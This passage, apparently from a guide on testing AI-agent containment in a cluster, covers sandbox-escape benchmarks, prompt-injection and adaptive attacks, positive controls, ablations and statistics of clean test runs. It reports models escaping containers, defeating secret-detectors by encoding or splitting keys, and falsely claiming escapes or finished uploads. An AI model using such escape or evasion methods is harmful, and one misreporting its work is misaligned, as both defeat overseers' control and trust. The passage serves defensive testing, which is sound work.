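The success signal needs careful design. Pirch and colleagues placed a monitor in the operating system's kernel instead of relying on an agent's own account, because an agent might undo an effect before anyone checks for it. The monitor had to follow every process the agent started, including those in separate containers. The company can avoid some of this difficulty by looking for the record at the receiving end, where its arrival proves a breach whatever route it took. If it doesn't arrive, it may still have gone to an address the testers were not watching, so they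 also need a log of all traffic leaving the cluster.

One weakness in the company's plan is that each scenario gets only two attempts. Its claim allows 20 attempts in total, which must cover the nine scenarios in the route table and a tenth, open scenario, in which the attacker receives only the goal and may use any route. A real attacker with 20 attempts would probably use most of them on the most promising route. The company could raise the total, or it could test every route briefly and then use the remaining attempts on the routes where the attacker came closest. If it chooses the second option, it should write into the plan beforehand how it will judge "closest".

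### Why counting scenarios says little

A suite of 50 scenarios may be no more thorough than one of ten, because all 50 may follow the same route. The number also depends on how finely somebody divides the techniques. Ante and Bajzek report that when MITRE's team adapted Microsoft's matrix, it merged two entries about access to the host's files into one, Escape to Host. That entry has no subdivisions, though according to MITRE's *Escape to Host* it includes misuse of a container's management connection, exploitation of software flaws, and escape from a virtual machine into the hypervisor. A tester who tries only one of these can mark the entry as covered, even though the others involve different parts of the enforcement path. The Swiss Data Science Center's *Containers Matrix*, a guide to the MITRE catalogue, warns against this and adds that covering every entry is not the goal.

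Equal scores can also hide different weaknesses. In Pirch and colleagues' results, seven of the 16 attacks succeeded against each of two agents, IronClaw and Nanobot, but only three attacks succeeded against both. Nanobot withstood all five attacks on its sandbox but let a malicious add-on tamper with the agent's memory, whereas an attacker could change IronClaw's configuration from outside the sandbox. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, so the seven successes were out of 12 applicable attacks for IronClaw and 15 for Nanobot.

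Counting the steps within an attack has a similar problem. MITRE also runs yearly evaluations of commercial products that monitor computers for signs of intrusion. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) explains that *coverage* in those evaluations is the number of steps in a staged attack that a product detected. A product could detect 19 of 20 steps and miss the one in which the data leaves the system.

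Nobody knows how many ways there are out of a cluster, so nobody can calculate what percentage of them the tests cover. It is more useful for the company to publish the route table, with the scenarios it ran on each route and its reasons for leaving others untested. Readers can then point out a missing route, which they can't do if the company reports only "95% coverage".

### Scenarios that the builders have not seen

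Even a good list of attacks becomes less useful once the builders of the defence have worked with it. For example, OpenClaw's security audit was supposed to flag a dangerous kind of program call, but Pirch and colleagues found that it detected the call in only one of its valid layouts. A test that used that layout would have passed. AEGIS detected one of the four attacks through an optional component that looks for known patterns of malicious instructions. If the people who write those patterns can see the test attack, they will almost certainly write one that matches it.

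The company should therefore have people who did not build the defence write some of the scenarios, and keep those scenarios from the builders until the configuration is frozen. Some of these should be variants on routes already in the table, to test whether a control stops a class of attack or only the familiar example. Others should use routes the builders did not list. If the cluster stops all the familiar scenarios but fails several of the held-back ones, the builders have probably fitted the defence to the test.

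When testers hold a scenario back from the builders, they should still give the attacker the full description of the cluster, including its defences. Once the builders have seen the scenario and repaired the fault it exposed, it becomes part of the ordinary suite, and the testers need new held-back scenarios for the next version.

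## How strong must the test attacker be?

A well-chosen scenario is of little use if the attacker is too weak to carry it out, because the log of a failed attack can look the same whether the boundary was strong or the attacker was weak. The clearest measurements of how much the attacker's strength matters come from SandboxEscapeBench, an escape benchmark that Marchand and colleagues built at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

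### The same weaknesses, different attackers

The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a weakness that the team planted and knew how to exploit. Four concern the orchestrator, eight the software that runs containers and its settings, and six the kernel. The attacker is a language model with a command line inside a container, usually with full administrator rights there. Its instructions are to get out, but they don't include where the weakness is. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which still confines a model that escapes the container. A run succeeds only if the model submits the exact contents of a file outside the container.

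A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, from under ten minutes at level 1 to an hour or two at level 5. Nine models attempted every task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in every run at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, each succeeded in 40% of its runs, with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for a rate based on few trials) of 26% to 56%. In the first published results, no model solved anything at levels 4 and 5.

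A tester can't assume that the latest version of a model is the strongest attacker. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, but it failed all 35 of its runs at level 3, where GPT-5 exploited three of the seven weaknesses. A tester who used only GPT-5.2 could have concluded that a boundary with any of those seven weaknesses was sound. Marchand and colleagues suspect that a change in training explains the result but could not check.

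### Attackers that give up

GPT-5.2 did poorly partly because it gave up early. In 92.3% of its failures, it stopped issuing commands before it had used up its tokens. Marchand and colleagues examined one transcript for each model and task, so this is probably 12 of 13 failures. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, gave up in 80% of its failures. Neither Opus 4.5 nor the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 ever gave up.

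Some models also refused tasks. GPT-5.2 turned down 4 of the 18 tasks in its first response, and it refused at some point in about 46% of its runs, typically by demanding proof of authorisation. The instructions already said that the model was helping an ethical security company, but the team made no further effort to persuade it. After a refusal, the test software told the model to carry on, and the model often did.

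Other models reported successes that had not happened. DeepSeek-R1 claimed to have escaped in 86.7% of the failures examined, and GPT-OSS-120B in 66.7%. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per run, including plausible but invented file contents. The exact-match check rejected them all. A tester who relied on the attacker's reports would have recorded false breaches. An attacker may also stop looking for a real way out after reporting a false success.

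An attack budget can overstate how hard the attacker tried. A report of "no breach in 2.5 million tokens" might describe a model that worked for 100,000 tokens and then declined to continue. Testers should report both the budget and how much of it the attacker used on the attack.

Testers also have to draw out a model's full ability with suitable instructions, tools and settings, which is called elicitation. The benchmark's attacker was a fairly simple agent without web search or lasting memory, and Marchand and colleagues expect that a better-equipped one might do better. Their success rates are therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve.

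### What tokens and knowledge buy

Across the benchmark, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

Each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Marchand and colleagues drew this curve by calculating what the success rate would have been if they had stopped every run earlier. Any tester who records when each breach happens can do the same without extra runs.

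The curve averages results from very different tasks. An attacker may make no progress against a particular weakness for a long time and then suddenly succeed, so finding no breach by 100,000 tokens does not rule the weakness out.

A tester can divide the same total number of tokens among a few long attempts or many short ones. On some tasks, the successful runs all needed a similar number of tokens, so repeating attempts that stop short of that number doesn't help. On others, the number varied widely, which suggests that several shorter attempts might work better than one long one. The company with the customer-records agent allows 50 million tokens for 20 attempts, or 2.5 million each if it divides them equally. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 failed most of their level-3 runs at that limit.

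An attacker can need fewer tokens if it knows what to look for. In a variation of the experiment, the team told the models which weakness was present. Below 100,000 tokens, this hint helped both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 a great deal, which suggests that finding the weakness is the main obstacle early on. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues think the hint may have narrowed GPT-5's search too soon, though they did not test this. The company should therefore point the attacker towards a suspected weakness in some attempts and let it search freely in others.

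### Claude Mythos Preview and the larger budget

Soon after releasing the benchmark, the team tested newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens per run. One of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, solved all 18 tasks at least once. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. The table shows the share of successful runs in the team's updated results.

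| Model | Token limit | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
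| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Mythos Preview had a token budget 40 times that of Opus 4.5, 100 million against 2.5 million. Marchand and colleagues did not run Opus 4.5 with 100 million tokens, and their tables do not include Mythos Preview's results at 2.5 million, so it is unknown how much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from the better model and how much from the extra tokens. Its smaller lead over Opus 4.6, 0.84 against 0.66, reflects a difference between the models because both had the same limit.

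Model capability and token budget probably reinforce each other. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* includes a chart from a different AISI test, a simulated 32-step network attack. Older models level off early, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber keep improving steeply beyond a million tokens. If the same is true of container escapes, extra tokens help stronger models more, and a token limit that was generous for one generation may be too low for the next.

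The size of the improvement also depends on which figure for Opus 4.5 one uses, because the paper has three:

- **0.49** fits 44 successes in 90 runs.
- **0.52** fits 44 successes in 84 runs, after the removal of some runs with errors. The 44 successes are not quite the same ones. The updated table counts two fewer at level 2, and two at level 5, where the main text still reports none.
- **56%** appears in the text as a share of runs, but it matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, 10 out of 18.

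In a like-for-like comparison, the improvement is from 10 tasks to 18, or from 0.52 of runs to 0.84. Comparing 0.49 with Mythos Preview's 100% would exaggerate the improvement.

Mythos Preview's result of "all 18 tasks" depended partly on luck. It solved one level-4 task in only one of its five runs. If its true success rate on that task is one in five, it had a 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 chance of failing all five runs, which would have left it with 17 tasks solved.

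The table also shows that every model that solved a level-5 task did better at level 5 than at level 4. Careless rating is an unlikely explanation, because two more experts rated the tasks independently and largely agreed with the original ratings. The tasks that take professionals longest are evidently not always the hardest for models, so testers shouldn't leave a weakness out of a threat model because an expert considers it difficult to exploit.

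On a fully patched cluster, the company's attacker might have to find a new vulnerability, an ability the benchmark does not measure. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the first results from March 2026, reports that every successful breakout used a vulnerability that was already public.

### Crashes and unintended escapes

In the longer runs, models also failed in a way the team had not seen before. They broke the sandbox while trying to exploit it and could then issue no more useful commands. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 20 of Opus 4.6's 31. The team counted 75 such failures across the newer models. In 18 of them, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, and in the rest, the models damaged the container or the software running it.

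Marchand and colleagues score a crash as a failure for the agent because in a real deployment it would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. That isn't always true, because Kubernetes restarts failed containers, and an agent that restarts with its container could get another attempt. A crash that takes down a shared machine also harms everyone else's work there, which may violate a different containment claim.

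Crashes can also make an attacker look weaker than it is. On the harder tasks, success stopped rising at very large budgets. Crashes caused much of this levelling-off, so it may not reflect a limit on the models' ability. The company should count crashes separately, rebuild the environment after each one, and let the attacker use the rest of its budget.

While developing the benchmark, the team also found four unplanned escapes. In two, a model logged in to the surrounding virtual machine with publicly known default credentials. In the other two, a model exploited a different kernel flaw from the one the task was about. The team closed each route, since these escapes meant the score no longer measured the intended skill. Unplanned escapes are valuable results in a containment test, though, so the company's open scenario, in which the attacker may use any route, deserves a good share of the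 budget.

### When attempts add up

The best evidence on repeated attempts comes from attacks on models' behaviour rather than on infrastructure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with AISI's sponsorship. Almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break the rules of their simulated jobs, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They used prompt injection, which means slipping deceptive instructions into what a model reads. They made about 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 succeeded.

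That is a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, yet every model broke its rules on every type of forbidden behaviour. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, then

P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p* = 0.034, 20 attempts would produce at least one success about half the time, and 100 attempts would do so 97% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, because participants saw the results immediately and refined their attacks.

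The organisers also selected successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt produced violations on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts brought this close to 100% for most models. These rates are much higher than the raw 3.4% because the attacker starts with a library of proven attacks.

Persistent attackers don't always succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks from a similar competition. For some pairs of model and behaviour, there was no successful attack to include.

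The company shouldn't apply the competition's percentages to its cluster. A language model may respond differently to the same message, whereas a firewall normally treats identical packets identically. Against most infrastructure, further attempts therefore help only if the attacker changes something each time or if timing matters, as when a pod starts before its egress policy takes effect.

### Attackers who adapt

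An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes tactics in response to it. The principle of testing against such attackers comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how the system works. Machine learning researchers relearned this lesson when they tried to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a wrong answer. Simple variations on known attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences.

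*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. It examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its rules. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested with fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose tools that made no use of the defence's design.

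Nasr and colleagues' attacker worked in a loop, proposing candidate attacks, scoring the results and using the best to produce the next batch. Depending on the defence, the attacker was a search program, a model trained by trial and error, a method that used the target model's internal calculations, or a group of people. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two defences that emphasise the user's real instructions had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. In a contest with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where all the fixed attacks had failed.

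These 12 defences all depend on how a language model reacts to text, so the 90% figure doesn't indicate how often gVisor or a firewall would fail. It is most relevant to containment that relies on a model, such as an AI monitor that reads an agent's commands and decides which to block. The lesson about method, though, applies to any test that uses a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues also observe that in ordinary computer security the best attacks still come mainly from people, aided by software. An AI attacker alone is therefore too weak if the company's threat model includes skilled people.

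They also object to budgets. They think an evaluation should not artificially restrict the attacker's computing power, and that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. A containment claim includes a budget, so it is weaker than they would like. The claim is still reasonable if the budget reflects the resources a real attacker could use. If it reflects only the resources the tester had, readers will think the claim is stronger than it is.

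### Setting the attacker's strength from the threat model

A workable rule is to give the test attacker at least as much of every resource as the threat model allows the real attacker, and then check that the test attacker used it. If that costs too much, the company should limit its claim to attackers with no more resources than it tested.

In the company's threat model, the attacker is the company's own agent. Suppose the agent uses 3 million tokens a day, and the company changes the model or the cluster software every 90 days. A hostile agent could use 270 million tokens trying to escape before the configuration changes. The planned test budget of 50 million tokens would match less than 17 days of the agent's use.

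The threat model also determines how to divide the token budget. If the company deletes the pod every night and the agent keeps no notes, the realistic test is 90 attempts of 3 million tokens each. If the agent has a lasting memory, the realistic test is one attempt of 270 million tokens, which could expose weaknesses that no 3-million-token attempt would.

| Setting | What the threat model requires | The company's choice |
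|---|---|---|
| Model | The most capable attacker it includes | The agent's own model, or another at least as capable if that one refuses; a new test when the model changes |
| Budget | What the attacker could spend while the claim applies | 270 million tokens, divided according to the agent's memory |
| Knowledge | Whatever the attacker could learn in that time | The full description of the cluster, with hints about suspected weaknesses in some attempts |
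| Elicitation | An attacker who wants to succeed | Clear permission to attack, suitable tools, prompts to continue, and a record of tokens spent trying |
| Adaptation | An attacker who learns from failure as far as its memory allows | The reason for each failure, and notes carried between attempts if the agent has a lasting memory |

The company can check these choices by running the same attacker on a separate copy of the cluster with planted weaknesses of increasing difficulty, much as SandboxEscapeBench does. If the attacker misses weaknesses that GPT-5 found with 2.5 million tokens, it is too weak for the test, however large its budget.

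## How can one tell that the defence, and not a broken test, stopped the attack?

Suppose the company gives a capable attacker the full budget, and the marked customer record never arrives at the outside server. The egress rule may have stopped it, but the attack might have failed even on a cluster without that rule. Before testers credit the defence, they have to rule out the other explanations, using a separate control for each.

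| Other explanation | Control that rules it out |
|---|---|
| The attack never worked | Run the same attack with the defence removed and confirm that it succeeds |
| The target was missing | Before each run, check that the marked record is in place and that the outside server answers |
| The attacker gave up or refused | Look for the attempt in a record made at the boundary, or replay the attack as a script |
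| The test equipment crashed | Check every component before and after the run, and void the run if one failed |
| A different layer intervened | Record which component refused, then repeat the attack with that component switched off |
| The data got out unnoticed | Send a marked record out on purpose, in several encodings, and confirm that the detector finds it |
| The defence blocks everything | Run ordinary tasks in the same configuration |

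### Removing the defence

A run with the defence removed is called a positive control. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small one for the Alibaba Cloud service of the same name, which gives each AI agent session its own virtual machine. The team tried two attacks, a destructive command and a theft of data over the network, on an ordinary Linux machine and inside AgentBay. On the ordinary machine, the command wrecked the system and the data reached an outside server. In AgentBay, the damage stayed within the session's own file system, and the network policy blocked the connection.

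This comparison shows that both attacks can work on an unprotected machine and that something about AgentBay changed the outcome. The cause is unclear because the two machines differ in their isolation, their network policy and the secrets stored on them, and Piao and colleagues did not test the defences separately. They also don't report the number of runs. In their list of contributions, they describe the evaluation as "with hypothetical data" without specifying which results that covers, so even the basic finding needs caution.

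A better positive control changes only one thing. The company should run the attack from the same pod image, on the same node and with the same plugin version, and remove only the egress rule. If the marked record still doesn't arrive, the attack is broken, and the earlier blocked runs are not evidence that the rule works. Each route needs its own positive control, since an attack that works through the lookup service doesn't show that an attack through shared files works too. Because a live cluster changes during a test, the company should repeat the controls at the end.

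When the attacker is a language model, a positive control gives a success rate instead of a yes or no. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested defences for a coding agent that reads malicious instructions planted in its files. With no defence, 7 of 14 attack runs did harm in one set of tests, and 12 of 36 did in another. With the strictest sandbox, no harm was recorded in 36 attack runs, but about 24 of those runs would probably have been harmless without it.

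A test of a useless defence can show no breach by luck. If an attack works half the time when nothing stops it, two runs will both be harmless 25% of the time, and five runs will all be harmless 3% of the time. Singh and Srinivasa ran each attack only twice per configuration. Their totals include the attacks that never worked, because leaving them out afterwards would have biased the comparison, but they warned readers not to count those attacks as prevented.

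Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording the actions in a successful undefended run and replaying them as a script. This rules out the possibility that the attacker gave up or refused, but a script can't adapt, so the test also needs a live attacker.

### Seventy-four attacks on one containment system

Scripts also make it practical to run a positive control for every attack in a large suite. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) wrote 74 scripted attacks to test a containment system for coding agents on a Mac. Commey argues that many real exploits work because a check approves a name, such as a file path, but the action affects a different object, such as another file the path leads to. The agent runs in a sandbox and can reach the outside only through a program called the broker. The broker identifies the file, program or network address a request would actually affect,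 then decides whether to allow it.

An automatic check determines whether the attacker reached the goal of each attack. Depending on the attack, it looks for marked secrets in the records of local servers, changed files, or traces of code that ran outside the workspace. Some attacks plant a file that a developer's own tools would run later. For several of these, the test software runs the file in the developer's place. If part of the test equipment fails, the trial is invalid, and the analysis program will not produce results from any set of trials that includes an invalid one.

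| Configuration | Succeeded | Held for a person | Blocked | Ordinary operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 0 | 46 of 46 |
| List of permitted commands, paths and hosts | 66 | 0 | 8 | 46 of 46 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around commands | 56 | 0 | 18 | 46 of 46 |
| Broker alone | 12 | 13 | 49 | 43 of 46 |
| Full system | 2 | 14 | 58 | 43 of 46 |

All 74 attacks succeeded with no defence, so every block in the other rows has a matching positive control. The sandbox in the third row, which resembles those in commercial coding agents, restricts the commands that an agent starts but not the agent's own process or planted files that run later. The broker alone held or blocked all but two of the attacks that went through it, but ten others bypassed it and succeeded. Putting the agent in a sandbox prevented those bypasses. The two attacks that beat the full system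 both sent an access key to a permitted address, one by encoding the key and the other by splitting it across two requests.

The difference between 56 and 2 comes partly from the choice of attacks. Eleven of them target the system's own request protocol and approval process, which the weaker designs lack, so those designs fail all 11. On the other 63 attacks, the permitted list with a command sandbox still let 45 through, far more than two. Commey imitated the commercial sandboxes instead of running them, and used one small software project on a single machine, so the percentages don't carry over to a cluster.

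### When a person has to decide

The full system held 14 attacks for a human reviewer, who never responded in these tests. A held attack has had no effect yet, so it isn't a breach, but it isn't a block either because the outcome depends on the reviewer's decision.

Commey's other results show roughly how much depends on the reviewer. When Commey removed the approval step, so that held requests went ahead, 13 of the 14 attacks succeeded and another layer stopped the remaining one. A reviewer who approved everything would therefore raise successful attacks from 2 of 74 (3%) to about 15 (20%).

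The tests of ordinary work assumed the opposite kind of reviewer, a simulated one who approved all eight requests that the system held. The full system can therefore achieve both its security result and its 43 completed operations only if the reviewer refuses every harmful request and approves every harmless one. The broker helps by showing the reviewer the real file instead of the name the agent used, but Commey did not study how accurate real reviewers would be or how tired they would get.

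Testers should report held attacks as a separate count. If a company claims that no data leaves without a person's approval, held attacks support the claim. If it claims that no data leaves at all, the reviewer is part of the enforcement path, so testers have to give real reviewers a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Until they have done that, the cautious choice is to count held attacks as successful attacks.

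### Measuring effects instead of decisions

A defence's log records the defence's decisions, which can differ from what happened. Singh and Srinivasa therefore scored their runs without using the log. They put a new secret token in the agent's files for each run. Two local servers stood in for an approved service and an unapproved one, and saved the requests they received. The test software also compared protected files before and after each run. A run counted as harmful if the token reached either server, if anything reached the unapproved one, or if a protected file changed.

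The comparison covered five configurations. The guard checks each action the model proposes. The strict sandbox cuts off the network and makes protected files read-only. The mediator sits outside the sandbox and sends approved requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent can still upload reports. The last configuration also searches each upload for complete lines from the file that holds the secret.

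| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, smaller set | Ordinary runs completed, smaller set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Ordinary runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
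| The same, with line matching | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The guard checked where a request was going but not what it contained, so the mediator delivered secrets to the approved service. A count of blocked requests would have missed these leaks. Line matching stopped them in the smaller set. In the larger set, the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line, and line matching did not detect it.

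The smaller set has 110 runs, made up of 11 tasks in five configurations, each run twice. The larger set has 30 tasks and 300 runs. Line matching failed twice in the larger set, both times against the same attack, so these failures reveal one weakness and don't support a failure rate of 2 in 36. A separate study of 72 runs found a second weakness, in which an attack that encoded the secret got past line matching in both of its runs. All of these tests used one fairly small model and hand-written attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

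Independent measurement can also miss leaks. In the 72-run study, the detector searched for the token in plain form and in certain encodings. When Singh and Srinivasa later decoded the saved requests, they found three leaks that the detector had missed, two of them with only the guard in place. This raised the number of harmful runs for the guard alone from 2 in 6 to 4 in 6. They could correct the result only because they had kept the requests as well as the detector's verdicts.

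The agents' own accounts of what happened were not reliable evidence. In another experiment, a defence blocked four uploads, and each time the agent claimed it had published its report.

Broken equipment can also look like a strict defence. In another follow-up, with 80 runs, the guard used a language model to judge suspicious actions. In 12 runs, the judge produced no readable verdict, and the guard blocked the action by default. When Singh and Srinivasa replayed the same inputs, the judge failed in the same cases because it used up its output limit before answering. With a larger limit, it produced a verdict in every replayed case. They rightly left the 12 runs unscored, because a block that follows a malfunction doesn't show that the judge can recognise an attack.

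### Which layer did the work?

When several layers protect the same boundary, a blocked attack shows only that at least one of them worked. In Singh and Srinivasa's main tests, some refusals were labelled as coming from the sandbox but actually came from a preliminary check in the test software, which blocked the action before it reached the sandbox. In the 72-run study, they used a disguised file path that the preliminary check didn't recognise, so the action reached the sandbox, which denied it.

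A tester can separate the effects of the layers with an ablation, which means removing one component, leaving the rest in place, and seeing which attacks start to succeed. Commey ran 12 ablations of single defences and two of pairs. Removing the approval step let 18 more attacks through, the most of any ablation. Removing a single defence can have no visible effect if another defence stops the same attack. Two of the defences protect against the same race attack, in which the attacker changes something between the system's check and its use of the result. Removing either one alone let no more attacks through, and the race attack failed in all 10 trials. With both removed, it succeeded in all 10.

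Layer-by-layer testing switches off the outer defences to see whether the next one holds alone. Podala Narasimha also proposes measuring attack success with no controls, with each layer alone, and with every layer on, which takes nine configurations for a seven-layer system. Seven ablations, each switching off one layer, would bring the total to a manageable 16, whereas testing every combination would take 2⁷ = 128.

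Suppose the company adds a firewall outside the node. It would run the same attack with neither defence, with the egress rule alone, with the firewall alone, and with both. The marked record should arrive only in the run with neither defence. If it also arrives in the run with the firewall alone, the company has only one working layer, not the two shown in its diagram. A test with both defences on would not reveal this, because the egress rule would still block the record.

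Switching a layer off gives the test attacker less access than breaking through it could. With gVisor disabled, the test attacker is still inside a container, whereas an attacker who had broken through gVisor might control the node and its egress rule. Testers therefore also need the assumed-breach scenarios.

Even if each layer holds alone against every attack in the suite, it doesn't follow that the layers fail independently. For two layers, A and B,

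P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose each of two layers would fail against one new attack in ten. If the failures are unrelated, both layers fail against one attack in 100, but if the same attacks defeat both, they both fail against one in ten. A suite in which neither layer failed can't show which case is closer to the truth, because it contains no failures to compare.

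Examining the design can reveal more about shared weaknesses than running such a suite. For example, Commey's system uses one list of file rules for both the broker and the sandbox around the programs it starts. This keeps the two consistent, but if the list omits a kind of file that some developer tool runs automatically, neither will protect it. Commey acknowledges that the list covers only known tools. Podala Narasimha assumes that the three barriers against the malicious log line are independent. Testers should look for anything that several layers share, such as a rule file, a kernel or an administrator's account, and then attack it.

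Adding a component can also weaken the defence as a whole. Singh and Srinivasa recorded no harmful runs out of 36 with the strict sandbox alone, but four out of 36 after adding the guard and the mediator, because the mediator gave the agent a path around the sandbox.

### Ordinary work in the same test

An egress test alone gives the same result whether a well-designed rule blocks the traffic or the network cable is unplugged. Testers therefore also have to run ordinary tasks in exactly the same configuration as the attacks.

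In one of their smallest experiments, Singh and Srinivasa let the mediator send only a few exact, pre-approved messages. It refused both attack uploads, which would have looked like a perfect result if they had run only attacks. But it also refused both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a different form from the one on the list. The attack messages had the same formatting fault, so the refusals alone didn't show that the defence had reacted to the secret. A revised version accepted either form of line break. In four new runs, it delivered both harmless reports and refused both attacks, this time because of their contents.

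The choice of ordinary tasks determines how much useful work a defence appears to block. Under the strict sandbox, every task that needed the network failed and every other task succeeded, in both the smaller and the larger task set. The sandbox completed 6 of 8 ordinary runs (75%) in the smaller set but 12 of 24 (50%) in the larger one, because the larger set had a greater share of network tasks.

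Short tasks can also understate how much a defence disrupts ordinary work. Commey's full system completed 43 of 46 single operations, or 93%, but only 4 of 7 complete workflows, because one forbidden step stops a workflow. The weaker designs completed all 7. While building the suite, Commey found that a protective setting had broken a routine command for comparing versions of a file. The ordinary tasks did not reveal the fault because they used only the command's summary form.

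Piao and colleagues tested ordinary work separately from their attacks. An agent scored 42.86% on 14 easy web tasks in AgentBay and 35.71% on a physical machine, a difference of one task. Those tasks needed connections to public websites, but the attack test relied on a policy that denies connections by default. Piao and colleagues don't specify whether both tests used the same policy, so the results don't show that one configuration can stop the theft and still let the agent do ordinary work.

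The company's agent doesn't need the internet, but it needs to read the customer database, find other services by name and save its reports. The company should mix tasks like these in with the attacks, including at least one legitimate use of every route that its controls restrict, and set the required completion rate before the test begins. If the agent can't look up the database's address, for instance, the testers should repair the cluster and rerun the attacks before crediting the egress rule with stopping any of them.

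## What follows when no attack succeeds?

A null result is a valid test in which no attack breached the boundary. The attacker was strong, the positive controls worked, the ordinary tasks ran, and the marked record never got out. How much this supports the containment claim depends partly on the number of runs and on what counts as a run.

### From zero breaches to an upper limit

Treat each run as an independent trial with the same unknown chance *p* of a breach. The chance that *n* runs all stay clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any value of *p* that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value that survives is the one-sided 95% upper limit:

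(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which doctors call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

| Clean runs | Upper limit | 3/*n* |
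|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Five clean runs are therefore compatible with an attack that works nearly half the time. The 95% means that a tester who always calculates the limit this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the attack's success rate on this cluster is below the limit, which would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

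A 1% chance per run sounds small, but it accumulates. Over 300 further runs, the chance of at least one breach would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

For any *n*, if the true breach rate equals the upper limit, the next *n* runs have a 95% chance of including at least one breach, because that is how the limit is defined.

The limit also depends on which runs are counted. In Singh and Srinivasa's larger set of tests, the strict sandbox had no harmful runs in 36, which gives a limit of 8%. If only about 12 of those runs contained an attack that would have worked with no defense in place, the limit on how often the sandbox fails against a working attack is about 22%.

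### What counts as one trial

Testers can easily produce 300 runs by replaying one recorded attack. Against a firewall, though, the runs after the first add no information unless their timing matters.

Trials are harder to count when the attacker learns from each attempt. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred probes, basing each one on the last, has carried out one trial. A second independent trial needs a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. By this rule, ten agents that share their findings are one attacker, and their joint campaign is one trial.

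The most realistic test can therefore have the smallest *n*. If the company's agent has a lasting memory, the test that fits the threat model is one long campaign, which counts as a single trial. If that trial is clean, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 95%. The campaign may still be good evidence, because such a persistent attacker would probably have found any weakness. But that argument depends on the attacker's ability, and a large number of probes can't make up for a weak attacker.

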